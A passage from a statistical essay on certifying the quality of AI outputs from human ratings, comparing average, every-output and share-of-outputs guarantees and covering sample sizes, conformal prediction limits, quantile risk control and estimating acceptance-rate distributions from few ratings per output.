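For outputs with a true acceptance rate of 0.95, publishing most of the list takes about as many ratings as certifying all of it. But if the outputs that fail are withheld, a few weak ones no longer prevent the rest from being published. If two of the 100 outputs have very low rates and the others have a rate of 0.99, about 87 of the good outputs will pass the test with 116 ratings per output, and almost certainly neither of the bad ones will.

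Bad outputs also take few ratings to find. When a test allows no rejections, the evaluator can stop rating an output as soon as somebody rejects it. An output that half of all people would accept then needs two ratings on average, and one that 80 percent would accept needs five. Stopping early doesn't change which outputs pass. Community Notes' largest AI writer uses a similar shortcut. A model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

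The developer can rewrite an output that fails and test it again, but the new version needs new ratings. Each attempt is also another chance for a bad output to pass by chance. If the developer plans for ten attempts and divides the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among them, certifying a single output takes 51 straight acceptances instead of 29.

On X, an AI can already redraft a community note in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that the system fairly readily replaces notes rated not helpful but sets a very high bar for changing one already rated helpful. This makes sense, since a changed note could lose the approval it already has.

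Withholding outputs also keeps many good ones from being seen. The R Street Institute found that raters approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes that received a verdict, yet only 18.0 percent of all AI notes appeared in public. Most of the others never got enough ratings. Notes with a verdict aren't a random sample, so the unseen ones may be worse, but a fair number were probably worth showing.

When X withholds a note, the post stays as it was, and a clinic that withholds an answer can have a nurse call back. But some users have nobody else to ask, and for them getting no answer may be worse than getting one that only 85 percent of people would accept.

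## The case for certifying a stated share of outputs

In an open-ended stream, the evaluator can rate only a sample of outputs, which may not include the rare bad ones. If one reply in a million is so poor that nobody would accept it, a random sample of 10,000 replies has a 99 percent chance of containing none of these. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, with one reply to each, users would get about 2,500 of them daily.

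A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a procedure for certifying every output draws N outputs at random and passes a flawless system with probability q. Now let a tiny share ε of the system's outputs be bad. With probability (1 − ε)^N the sample contains none of them, and the evaluator sees exactly what a flawless system would have produced. The flawed system therefore passes with a probability of at least

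q × (1 − ε)^N.

To certify the every-output claim, the evaluator has to keep this expression at or below 5 percent for every ε above zero. It approaches q as ε shrinks, so q can't exceed 5 percent either. A valid procedure would thus fail flawless systems at least 95 percent of the time, even if the evaluator knew the exact acceptance rate of each sampled output.

Certifying every output requires knowledge from outside the sample, such as a guarantee that the system picks its replies from a list of 150. Without that knowledge, a sample can at most support a limit on how common bad outputs are, and the share claim sets that kind of limit.

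### Predictions for individual patients

Statisticians ran into a similar limit when they tried to make predictions reliable for each individual. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 points. Conformal prediction can make such ranges correct for 95 percent of patients on average, without assumptions about how the data are distributed. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Each patient would rather have a 95 percent guarantee for people exactly like them.

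Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can give that guarantee without assumptions about the data's distribution. If a method's ranges contain the outcome with 95 percent probability for almost every individual, whatever that distribution is, they have infinite expected length for almost all individuals except those whose exact characteristics recur in the population.

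Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10 percent of patients. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5 percent coverage on average. The misses then affect at most 0.5 percent of all patients, which is 5 percent of a subgroup of the minimum size. This makes the ranges very wide, but the paper's main theorem is that no assumption-free method can do essentially better.

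Despite these results, a method can still guarantee average coverage, or coverage within a few groups that the statistician chose in advance, such as men under 25. Statisticians can also add assumptions. For example, *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) obtains exact coverage for each case by assuming a certain structure in the data. A method may also cover every patient well even though nobody can guarantee it without assumptions.

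For ratings, an output takes the place of the patient, and a random rater accepting the output takes the place of the range being correct. Average coverage corresponds to μ, and coverage for one patient to p_i. The crude method also works here. If μ is at least 0.99, every group of outputs that makes up at least a tenth of the stream has an average acceptance of at least 0.9.

But the theorem concerns how far a doctor must widen a range to be almost certain that it is right. An evaluator has no range to widen, because people either accept an output or they don't. The simple sampling argument above, not the theorem, is therefore the reason an evaluator can't certify every output of a stream.

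The theorem also concerns data with one outcome per patient, whereas an evaluator can show the same output to many raters. A related result for yes-or-no outcomes shows that this makes a big difference. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derived a minimum length for confidence intervals around the probability of a "yes" in a new case. Suppose every output of a system has an acceptance rate of exactly 0.9 and the evaluator collects one rating per output. By Barber's formula, assumption-free 95 percent intervals for a new output's acceptance rate would have an average length of at least 0.75, no matter how many outputs were rated. The ratings would look the same if everybody accepted 90 percent of the outputs and nobody accepted the rest. With several ratings per output, the evaluator can tell these two systems apart.

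The difficulty also disappears when the outputs come from a short list and keep recurring. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with a finite set of cases, the intervals shrink toward zero width as data accumulate. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) puts the limit on the effective number of distinct outputs at the square of the sample size. With 10,000 ratings, that number would have to be well below 100 million, so that some outputs appear in the sample more than once.

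### Relaxed guarantees

Researchers have more recently looked for guarantees between the average and the individual. In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) treat the miss rate as varying from case to case. An average guarantee limits the mean of this rate, and an individual guarantee limits its maximum. Lee and Ren limit the mean of its k-th power, which gives large miss rates more weight.

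With a target of 10 percent, the share of cases with a miss rate of 20 percent or more is at most (0.1/0.2)^k. This bound is a half for k = 1, a quarter for k = 2 and an eighth for k = 3. The guarantee for k = 2 therefore implies a kind of share claim, that coverage exceeds 80 percent in at least 75 percent of cases.

The "cases" here are usually neighborhoods of similar individuals. Since each individual has only one outcome, Lee and Ren pair up individuals and give more weight to pairs in the same neighborhood, to imitate having two outcomes for one person. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, had already obtained the guarantee for k = 2 at the level of individuals, using data with repeated outcomes. Repeated ratings help because the chance that two random raters both reject a random output is the mean of (1 − p_i)², which can't be estimated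 from single ratings.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the stronger guarantee kept miss rates low across individuals. It widened the ranges only a little when the underlying model was accurate, and more when the model was poor. Another approach is to estimate how far a method is from covering each case, without guaranteeing anything. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides metrics and software for this.

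### The 59-of-59 rule

A certified share claim involves three numbers: the share of raters who must accept an output, the share of outputs that must reach that level, and the confidence in the result. With the values used here, the evaluator is 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of outputs are each accepted by at least 90 percent of raters.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of guarantee to a chatbot, seeking 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of its responses had a toxicity score of at most 0.05. They tested 20 sets of instructions for the chatbot on 3,500 user queries, using one model to score toxicity and another to score helpfulness. The set with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit on new queries. With that set, the response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested bombing a roller coaster.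 The most helpful set that had passed the toxicity test also met the limit on new queries, and with it the chatbot refused the roller coaster request.

Certifying a share is easy if the evaluator knows whether each sampled output is good, which here means that its p_i is at least 0.9. Suppose fewer than 95 percent of the system's outputs are good. A random sample of 59 outputs then contains only good ones with a probability below

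0.95^59 = 4.85 percent.

With 58 outputs the limit would be 5.1 percent, so the smallest result that certifies the claim is 59 good outputs out of 59. That is enough whether the system produces a thousand replies a day or a billion.

Many good systems fail this test, as they do other tests that allow no failures. A system whose outputs are 99 percent good has only a 55 percent chance of passing, because all 59 sampled outputs must be good. If the evaluator instead plans to test 124 outputs and allow up to two bad ones, the chance of passing rises to 87 percent.

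### Correcting for imperfect tests

In practice the evaluator doesn't know p_i and has to test each sampled output on raters, for example by requiring that all 29 of 29 raters accept it. Some bad outputs pass by luck, so the share that pass can exceed the share that are good.

Let s be the true share of good outputs and r the long-run share that pass. Good outputs pass at most 100 percent of the time, and bad ones at most 5 percent of the time, so

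r ≤ s + 0.05 × (1 − s), which gives s ≥ (r − 0.05)/0.95.

To show that s is at least 0.95, the evaluator must therefore show that r is at least 0.9525. If each output has its own raters, the test results are independent, and 62 passes out of 62 are enough, because 0.9525^62 is 4.9 percent. The correction adds only three outputs to the original 59.

The larger problem is that good outputs often fail. In this table, every output is good, so the true share is 100 percent:

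| Ratings per output | Rejections allowed | Pass rate if every p_i is 0.95 | Share the bound supports | Pass rate if every p_i is 0.99 | Share the bound supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 19% | 75% | 73% |
| 89 | 4 | 54% | 52% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 180 | 11 | 81% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 526 | 41 | 99.8% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 29 ratings per output and acceptance rates of 0.95, r is about 0.23 and the bound is (0.23 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.19. Even after testing a million outputs, the evaluator could not certify that more than a fifth of them are good, because more outputs only make the estimate of r more precise. Collecting more ratings per output would raise r.

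With 526 ratings for each of 62 outputs, a system whose outputs all have an acceptance rate of 0.95 would pass about 87 percent of the time. This takes 32,612 ratings in total, compared with 52,600 to certify every output on a list of 100, and 180 to certify the average. If the acceptance rates are all 0.99, 89 ratings per output are enough, or 5,518 in total.

The test for each output can have an error rate higher than 5 percent. With a 20 percent error rate, the bound becomes (r − 0.2)/0.8, and all 74 outputs must pass. But each output then needs only about 330 ratings, so for acceptance rates of 0.95 the total falls to roughly 25,000 ratings, with about an 80 percent chance of passing. The final certificate still has a 5 percent error rate.

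### Quantile risk control

A pass-or-fail test treats an output that 88 percent of people accept the same as one that nobody accepts. *Quantile Risk Control*, by Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), describes a method that uses the size of each failure. The evaluator gives each output a loss, here its rejection rate, 1 − p_i. The share claim then means that the 95th percentile of the losses is at most 0.1.

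Assuming for now that the evaluator knows the losses of the sampled outputs, the method has four steps:

1. Draw n outputs at random and sort their losses from smallest to largest. For each sorted loss, consider the share of all the system's outputs that do no worse. If no two losses are equal, these n unknown shares behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the losses. Choose a statistic that measures how low the shares are.
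2. Calculate the value that this statistic reaches or exceeds at least 95 percent of the time.
3. Convert that value into a minimum share for each sorted loss. With 95 percent confidence, all these minimums hold at once, and together they form a staircase-shaped lower limit on the distribution of losses.
4. Read the desired measure off the staircase, such as the 95th percentile, the mean, or the average loss among the worst 5 percent of outputs.

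An evaluator who cares about only one percentile needs only one of the sorted losses. The largest of 59 losses falls below the 95th percentile with probability at most 0.95^59, so the 59-of-59 rule is a special case of the method.

Snell and colleagues found that this simple version worked best for a single percentile. In an image-recognition task, it guaranteed a loss of at most 0.166 at the chosen percentile, where the actual loss was about 0.13. The best version that bounds the whole distribution gave a limit of 0.179, and a limit derived from the mean was much looser, at 0.968. Bounding the whole distribution is more useful for someone who wants several measures or wants to choose the measure after seeing the data.

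They also found that the choice of target affects which version of a system looks best. When they selected the version with the best guarantee for the mean, the guaranteed mean loss was 0.088 and the guaranteed percentile was 0.203. Selecting for the percentile instead raised the guaranteed mean loss to 0.101 and lowered the guaranteed percentile to 0.179. A developer who plans to certify a share should therefore not choose among versions by average acceptance alone.

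Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* that the older limits are often much looser than they need to be. Their method uses the n sorted losses as the boundaries of n + 1 bins and asks how the losses of the next m outputs will fall into them. If the old and new outputs come independently from the same stream, every possible set of bin counts has the same probability,

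m! × n!/(m + n)!.

With two rated outputs and two new ones, for instance, there are six possible sets of counts, so the chance that both new outputs are worse than both rated ones is one in six.

The method then assigns each new output the largest loss in its bin, calculates the overall risk for each set of counts, and picks a limit that 95 percent of those risks stay within. When there are too many sets to list, a computer draws a random sample of them. In one image-labeling test, Shi and colleagues set a target risk of 0.4, measured as the average loss between the 85th and 95th percentiles. The actual risk differed from the target by an average of 0.309 with the best older method and 0.066 with the new one, so the older method was far more cautious than necessary.

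Their main results concern averages over a range of percentiles, so they don't show a similar gain for a single share claim. But the bins are also useful for certifying a limited batch. Suppose a clinic wants at most five bad outputs among the next 100. If the evaluator knows the acceptance rates of the sampled outputs, the bin probabilities imply that a sample of 64 outputs, all good, is enough. This is slightly more than the 59 needed for the long-run share, because a batch of 100 can contain more bad outputs than usual by chance.

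### Why the loss has to be a rejection rate

Collecting one rating per output would save money, but the 95th percentile loss would then show only whether average acceptance is at least 0.95. With a loss of 0 for an acceptance and 1 for a rejection, that percentile is 1 if more than 5 percent of all ratings are rejections and 0 otherwise. A system whose outputs all have an acceptance rate of 0.9 would have a 95th percentile loss of 1, even though it satisfies the share claim.

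A handful of ratings per output can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose 89 percent of people would accept each output, so none reaches 90 percent. With ten raters per output, 70 percent of the outputs would still get at least nine acceptances. Quantile risk control would give a valid guarantee about the scores from ten raters, but not about the whole rater population. The evaluator has to collect enough ratings to make this noise small, use the correction for imperfect tests, or estimate the whole distribution of p_i from few ratings, which a later section discusses.

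### Objections from both sides

Defenders of the every-output claim can object that certifying a stated share still allows bad outputs. A system can pass even if one output in twenty is acceptable to nobody. At 2.5 billion replies a day, that would be 125 million bad replies. All of them could go to speakers of one language, as they could under an average claim.

The evaluator can certify a higher share, or certify a share separately for each language. Certifying that 99 percent of outputs are good requires a sample of 299 outputs that are all good or, after the correction, 314 that all pass. At 526 ratings per output, the larger sample needs about 165,000 ratings, and a system with acceptance rates of 0.95 would still fail about half the time. But no sample from a stream, however large, can reduce the tolerance to zero, so the objection is to relying on a sample at all.

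Defenders of the average raise a different objection, that the share claim can favor the worse system. If 89 percent of people accept each output, no output reaches the 90 percent threshold, and the system fails with an average acceptance of 89 percent. Another system can pass with an average of only 85.5 percent, as in an earlier example. An evaluator can guard against this by also certifying the average, and the staircase from quantile risk control provides limits for both.

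Two thresholds are also harder to explain than one. "At least 95 percent of outputs are acceptable to at least 90 percent of people" is hard to take in, and adding "with 95 percent confidence" makes it harder. Some readers will multiply 95 percent by 90 percent and conclude that people accept 85.5 percent of outputs, but that is only the lowest average consistent with the claim. "At least 19 of every 20 answers are acceptable to at least nine out of ten people" is easier to read, but many people will still remember only one of the two numbers.

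## What an average reveals about single outputs

Defenders of average acceptance can avoid a second threshold by requiring a higher average. How well this works depends on how high the average is.

Suppose a share F of a system's outputs have acceptance rates below 0.9. More than 10 percent of people reject each of these outputs, so together they add more than 0.1 × F to the average rejection rate, which is 1 − μ. It follows that

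F ≤ (1 − μ)/0.1.

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its mean. The same argument works for any cutoff c below 1. The share of outputs with an acceptance rate of c or less is at most (1 − μ)/(1 − c), where μ is the average acceptance rate.

| Average acceptance | Most outputs that can be below 0.9 | Most that can be at 0.5 or less | Most that can be at 0 |
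|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | almost all | 20% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.995 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

An average acceptance rate of 0.9 does not guarantee that any particular share of outputs reaches 0.9. If 99 percent of outputs have a rate of 0.899 and the rest have a rate of 0.999, the average is exactly 0.9, but only 1 percent of outputs reach 0.9.

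If the average acceptance rate is exactly 90 percent, every output can reach 90 percent only if all outputs have the same acceptance rate. Any output above 90 percent raises the average, so at least one other output must be below 90 percent to bring it back down.

Users accepted 92.9 percent of the responses they rated from the German rheumatology chatbots. Even if that were the true average, up to 71 percent of the responses could have acceptance rates below 90 percent.

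A much higher average can certify the share claim with only one rating per output. If μ is at least 0.995, at most 5 percent of outputs have acceptance rates below 0.9, and 598 acceptances in 598 single ratings are enough to certify that average. A system with a true average of 0.999 passes this test 55 percent of the time. With 1,260 ratings and up to two rejections allowed, it passes 87 percent of the time. The direct method in the previous section took 5,518 ratings for a system whose outputs all had a rate of 0.99. The single-rating test wouldn't work for that system because its average is below 0.995, even though all its outputs are well above 0.9.

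### Adding the variance

To reach the Markov limit with an average of 0.95, a system would need an unusual split, with half its outputs having acceptance rates just below 0.9 and the other half at 1. If acceptance rates cluster more closely around the average, fewer outputs can fall below 0.9.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the acceptance rates, so that σ² is the variance of p_i. For an average above 0.9, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality, gives

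F ≤ σ²/(σ² + (μ − 0.9)²).

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) contains a short proof. Measure how far each output falls below the average, in standard deviations, and call this Z. It has mean 0 and variance 1. An output at 0.9 has Z = v, where v = (μ − 0.9)/σ. Now consider the quantity

((1 + vZ)/(1 + v²))².

This quantity is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ v. The share of outputs with Z ≥ v therefore can't exceed the quantity's mean, which is 1/(1 + v²). Substituting for v gives the formula above.

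With an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, at most 13.8 percent of outputs can be below 0.9, compared with 50 percent under the Markov bound. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the new bound is also 50 percent. It improves on Markov's only if the variance is less than (1 − μ)(μ − 0.9). If the average is exactly 0.9, knowing the variance doesn't help with this threshold, because μ − 0.9 is then 0 and the bound is 100 percent.

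Knowing the variance helps much more with very bad outputs. If the average acceptance rate is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.05, at most 1.5 percent of outputs can have an acceptance rate of 0.5 or less. With the average alone, the limit is 20 percent. An evaluator who is mainly worried about outputs that most people would reject can therefore learn a lot from the average and variance together.

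### More typical distributions

Both bounds describe worst cases. For a more ordinary case, suppose the acceptance rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). When b is 1, the share of outputs with acceptance rates below x is x^a.

If acceptance rates across outputs follow a Beta(9,1) distribution, the mean is 0.9, but 39 percent of outputs (0.9^9) have rates below 0.9. With Beta(19,1), the mean is 0.95 and 13.5 percent of outputs are below 0.9. The one-sided Chebyshev bound for that distribution is 47.5 percent, more than three times the actual share. With Beta(99,1), the mean is 0.99 and 0.003 percent of outputs are below 0.9, compared with 10 percent in the worst case for any distribution with that mean.

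The choice of Beta distribution matters even when the mean stays the same:

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Outputs below 0.9 | Outputs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 46% | almost none |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 39% | 0.2% |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.21 | 22% | 7.7% |

The system with the most uneven outputs has the fewest below 0.9. A small number of very bad outputs bring its average down to 0.9, while most of the others are close to 1. This system would rank above the other two under the share claim, although it produces far more outputs that most people reject.

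If acceptance rates follow the Beta(a,1) shape, the share claim can be certified with fewer ratings. An average of about 0.966 would be enough for 95 percent of outputs to reach 0.9, and 87 acceptances in 87 single ratings would certify that average. Without the assumption, the average has to be 0.995, and certifying it takes at least 598 ratings. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how acceptance rates vary in practice. A later section covers distributions fitted to real ratings.

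### What K ratings per output can show

An evaluator might hope to avoid such assumptions by rating enough outputs. But more outputs can't make up for too few ratings of each.

Suppose K different people, drawn at random for each output, judge it. An output with acceptance rate p gets x acceptances with probability

C(K, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(K − x),

where C(K, x) is the number of ways to choose x raters out of K. Multiplying this out gives a sum of powers of p, none higher than p^K. The share of all outputs that get x acceptances therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^K. Statisticians call these averages the first K moments of the distribution. Two systems with the same first K moments produce the same pattern of ratings, even if the evaluator rates a billion outputs.

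One rating per output is enough to estimate the average acceptance rate, but estimating how much the rate varies between outputs requires at least two. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes a simple way to estimate the moments of the distribution of acceptance rates. The estimate of the second moment is the share of rater pairs in which both raters accepted the output, averaged over outputs. If four of five raters accept an output, six of the ten possible pairs consist of two acceptances, so the output contributes 0.6 to that average.

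Here are three systems with the same average acceptance, 0.9, and the same variance, 0.0025:

| System | Acceptance rates of its outputs | Share that reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% at 1.0 and 80% at 0.875 | 20% |
| B | 50% at 0.95 and 50% at 0.85 | 50% |
| C | 80% at 0.925 and 20% at 0.80 | 80% |

For all three systems, two people rating the same output both accept it 81.25 percent of the time, disagree 17.5 percent of the time, and both reject it 1.25 percent of the time. An evaluator with two ratings per output therefore can't tell whether a fifth or four-fifths of the outputs are accepted by at least 90 percent of raters.

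With a third rating per output, an evaluator could in principle tell the systems apart, but the difference is tiny. All three raters accept an output 73.59 percent of the time for system A, 73.58 percent for B and 73.56 percent for C. Even an evaluator who already knew that the system was either A or C would need about 50,000 outputs with three ratings each to identify it with a 5 percent risk of one kind of error and a 20 percent risk of the other.

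Even the variance in acceptance rates across outputs is hard to estimate. Two raters would disagree 18 percent of the time if every output had an acceptance rate of 0.9, and 17.5 percent of the time if the rates averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With two ratings per output, it takes about 8,500 outputs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

Certifying the share claim through the Chebyshev bound is harder still. With an average of 0.95, the standard deviation of the outputs' acceptance rates would have to be at most 0.0115. Showing this with pairs of ratings would take about 800,000 outputs, even if every output had a rate of exactly 0.95. For the same system, 526 ratings for each of 62 outputs, or 32,612 in total, gave an 87 percent chance of certifying the share directly.

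### When two ratings are enough

Sometimes the first two moments are enough to show that nearly all individual cases are close to the average. In an example from Tian and colleagues, somebody flips each of many coins twice, and the four possible results each come up about a quarter of the time. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair. If some favored heads and others tails, more than half the coins would land the same way twice.

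The same reasoning works for ratings. If both raters accept 81 percent of the outputs, disagree on 18 percent and both reject 1 percent, the variance is zero, so every output has a rate of 0.9. Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025), in *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data*, examined this problem in medicine, where researchers want to know whether a treatment works equally well across small studies before they pool the results. They showed that a test can detect any given departure from equal rates with as few as two patients per study, if there are enough studies.

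If a system's average acceptance rate is exactly 0.9, a test for variation in acceptance between outputs could disprove the claim that every output reaches 0.9, because any variation means that some outputs are below 0.9. The test couldn't certify the claim, because it might miss a small amount of variation.

### Lord's test-score problem

The moment limit is an old problem in educational testing. In the 1960s, Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service wanted to know how ability was distributed among people who took a short test. Each person has a true score, the share of questions they would answer correctly on average, but the examiner sees only the number of correct answers. An output with K ratings is like a person who answers K questions, and its acceptance rate is like the true score.

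In *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (an Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, Lord (1967) pointed out that a test with n questions determines only the first n moments of the true scores, so even infinitely many test-takers would leave the distribution undetermined. Lord argued that this matters little if the distribution is smooth and the test is long enough. A polynomial with about as many terms as there are questions should fit any smooth distribution closely, and two distributions with the same first n moments have the same best-fitting polynomial. Smooth distributions that share these moments should therefore differ negligibly on tests with more than 15 questions.

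A smooth solution is hard to find from a sample. Lord looked for a distribution that exactly fitted the scores of 3,135 people on a 15-question test. The observed scores looked quite regular, but the resulting distribution swung wildly up and down and included negative frequencies, which are impossible. To fix this, he grouped neighboring scores and chose the smoothest distribution that fitted the groups.

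Smoothness is a fairly natural assumption for human ability but may be less so for AI outputs, because one broken feature or unsupported language can produce a separate cluster of bad outputs. Systems A, B and C are not smooth in Lord's sense, since each has two sharply separated groups.

### How fast the error shrinks

Later work measured how much the missing moments matter. The usual measure of error is the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, it is the average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. If every output has a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and the estimate puts them all at 0.88, the distance is 0.02.

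The simplest estimate treats each output's observed share of acceptances as its true rate. With K ratings per output, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K at best, no matter how many outputs there are. Tian and colleagues instead looked for a distribution whose moments matched the estimated ones, and proved that with enough outputs the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K. No method can do much better, because for any method, some distribution leads to an expected error above 1/(4K), which is 0.05 with five ratings per output and 0.01 with 25.

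The guarantee for Tian and colleagues' method is less useful in practice than its rate suggests. With ten ratings per output, the proven upper bound on the error is never below π/10, or 0.31, and getting near that value takes an astronomical number of outputs. Errors on real data are much smaller than these worst-case bounds, and Tian and colleagues report that the method works well on political and sports data, but an evaluator who needs a certificate can't rely on typical performance.

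*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) showed that maximum likelihood, a more familiar method, does just as well. It picks the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. Its error is of order 1/K when K is small compared with log N, where N is the number of outputs. For somewhat larger K, the error is of order 1/√(K log N), so adding outputs reduces it slightly. The 2019 paper proved this for K up to roughly N^(2/9), and *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) extended the range to roughly N^(1/4).

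However, maximum likelihood can't distinguish between distributions that fit the counts equally well, and Vinayak and colleagues note that there can be many. With two ratings per output, systems A, B and C all have the same likelihood, so which one a program reports depends on details such as where its search starts.

A small earth mover's error also doesn't guarantee a small error in the share of outputs above 0.9. The distance between systems A and C is only 0.06, but 20 percent of outputs pass in one and 80 percent in the other. Many outputs lie close to the threshold, so small shifts in their acceptance rates change how many pass.

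### Bounds on the share

When several distributions fit the data equally well, a study can report the range of answers they allow instead of choosing one. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) did this for racial discrimination in hiring. They used experiments in which researchers had sent each employer a few fictitious applications, some with distinctively white names and others with distinctively Black names. A few applications per job determine only some moments of the callback rates, so they searched all distributions with those moments for the one with the fewest discriminating jobs. They found that at least 13 percent of jobs discriminated against Black applicants in one experiment and at least 17 percent in another.

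The same search is possible for acceptance rates, but with two ratings per output the range is very wide. With a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.0025, the share of outputs that reach 0.9 can be anywhere from about 2.5 to 99.7 percent. In the 99.7 percent case, 97.2 percent of outputs have an acceptance rate of exactly 0.9, 2.5 percent have a rate of 1 and about 0.3 percent have a rate of 0. If the rate of the largest group drops very slightly, with tiny adjustments elsewhere to keep the mean and variance the same, only about 2.5 percent of outputs reach 0.9.

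Kline and Walters had an easier question because jobs that treat white and Black applicants alike produce a known split of callbacks between the two groups, given the total number of callbacks. Any departure from that split must come from jobs that discriminate. No such pattern separates outputs with acceptance rates just above 0.9 from those just below.

Systems A and C are stronger examples than the extreme range, which may seem like a quibble because a difference between 0.8999 and 0.9 hardly matters to users. Four-fifths of A's outputs are 2.5 percentage points below the threshold, and four-fifths of C's are 2.5 points above it.

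### Results for smooth distributions

In October 2026, statisticians worked out how much Lord's smoothness assumption helps. Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, asked how accurately any method can estimate the height of the distribution's curve at a given point. They describe smoothness by a number s, which is roughly how many times one can differentiate the curve before it becomes irregular. They found three ranges:

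- If K is at most about log N, the error is of order K^(−s), and collecting ratings of more outputs does not reduce it.
- For larger K, the error depends on both K and N.
- Once K reaches about N^(2/(2s+1)), the error is of the same order as if the evaluator knew each sampled output's true rate.

With 10,000 outputs and s = 2, the first range ends at about nine ratings per output and the last begins at about 40, ignoring constant factors, which the theory doesn't specify. In the first range, doubling the ratings per output cuts the unavoidable error to a quarter. For a rougher curve with s = 1, doubling them only halves the error, and the last range begins at about 460 ratings per output.

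AI evaluations commonly collect three to five ratings per output, which would be in the first range for any sample of more than about 150 outputs. Adding outputs would then do little to reveal the shape of the distribution. However, Lee and Kennedy studied the height of the curve at one point, not the share of outputs below 0.9. The share may be somewhat easier to estimate because it adds up many points, but the moment limit also applies to it.

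Evaluators often collect different numbers of ratings for different outputs. *Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (Lee, Baćak and Kennedy, 2026) studies a common estimator that places a small bump at each observed rate and adds the bumps up. The estimator's error depends on the harmonic mean of the numbers of ratings, which gives small numbers a lot of weight. If half the outputs have two ratings and half have 50, the ordinary mean is 26 but the harmonic mean is 3.8. A few outputs with very few ratings have little effect on the error, but a large group of them can make the estimate unreliable.

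### Fitting Beta distributions

Evaluators who can't collect many ratings per output can assume a specific shape for the distribution of acceptance rates across outputs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, November 2026) does this for AI systems that attempt each task several times. It assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a mixture of one to four Beta distributions, fits each version by maximum likelihood, and chooses among them with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

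Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita tested the method on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They gave it only five attempts per task and compared its estimates with those from all 80. One quantity they estimated was the probability that a system succeeds in all of 60 attempts at a random task. For ratings, this corresponds to the chance that 60 random people all accept a random output.

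| Tasks | Average error of the simple estimate | Average error of the Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions, first collection (30 tasks per benchmark) | 17.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Mathematics competitions, second collection (30 to 53 tasks) | 23.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Graduate-level questions (3,600 tasks) | 14.5 points | 1.8 points |

The simple estimate does badly because it puts the success rate at 100 percent whenever the system succeeds in five out of five attempts. A system with a true success rate of 90 percent on a task will succeed five times in a row 59 percent of the time, but 60 times in a row only 0.2 percent of the time.

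Tironi and colleagues also calculated 95 percent confidence intervals. On a mathematics competition with 30 tasks, all 60 intervals, covering 20 models on three measures, contained the value from the full data. This is encouraging, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average, so most of them were unlikely to miss that value.

The mixture was most useful for predicting beyond the number of attempts made. When at least as many attempts had been made as the target required, direct counting was more accurate on all three groups of tasks, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case.

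The probability of 60 successes in a row also differs from the share of tasks with success rates above 0.9, because it depends almost entirely on tasks with rates very close to 1. A second experiment comes closer to the share claim because it estimated a whole distribution. Tironi and colleagues treated 100 differently worded prompts as the units and estimated how a model's accuracy on a knowledge test varied among them. With 300 answers, about three per prompt, the average earth mover's error was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for an earlier method using the same answers. With 1,500 answers, the errors were 1.5 and 3.1 points.

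These are good results for so few answers, but an error of 3.7 points is more than half the difference between systems A and C. The lower end of the distribution matters most for finding bad outputs, and on one of the three benchmarks, the earlier method estimated the 5th percentile better at every sample size.

### What the assumed shape adds

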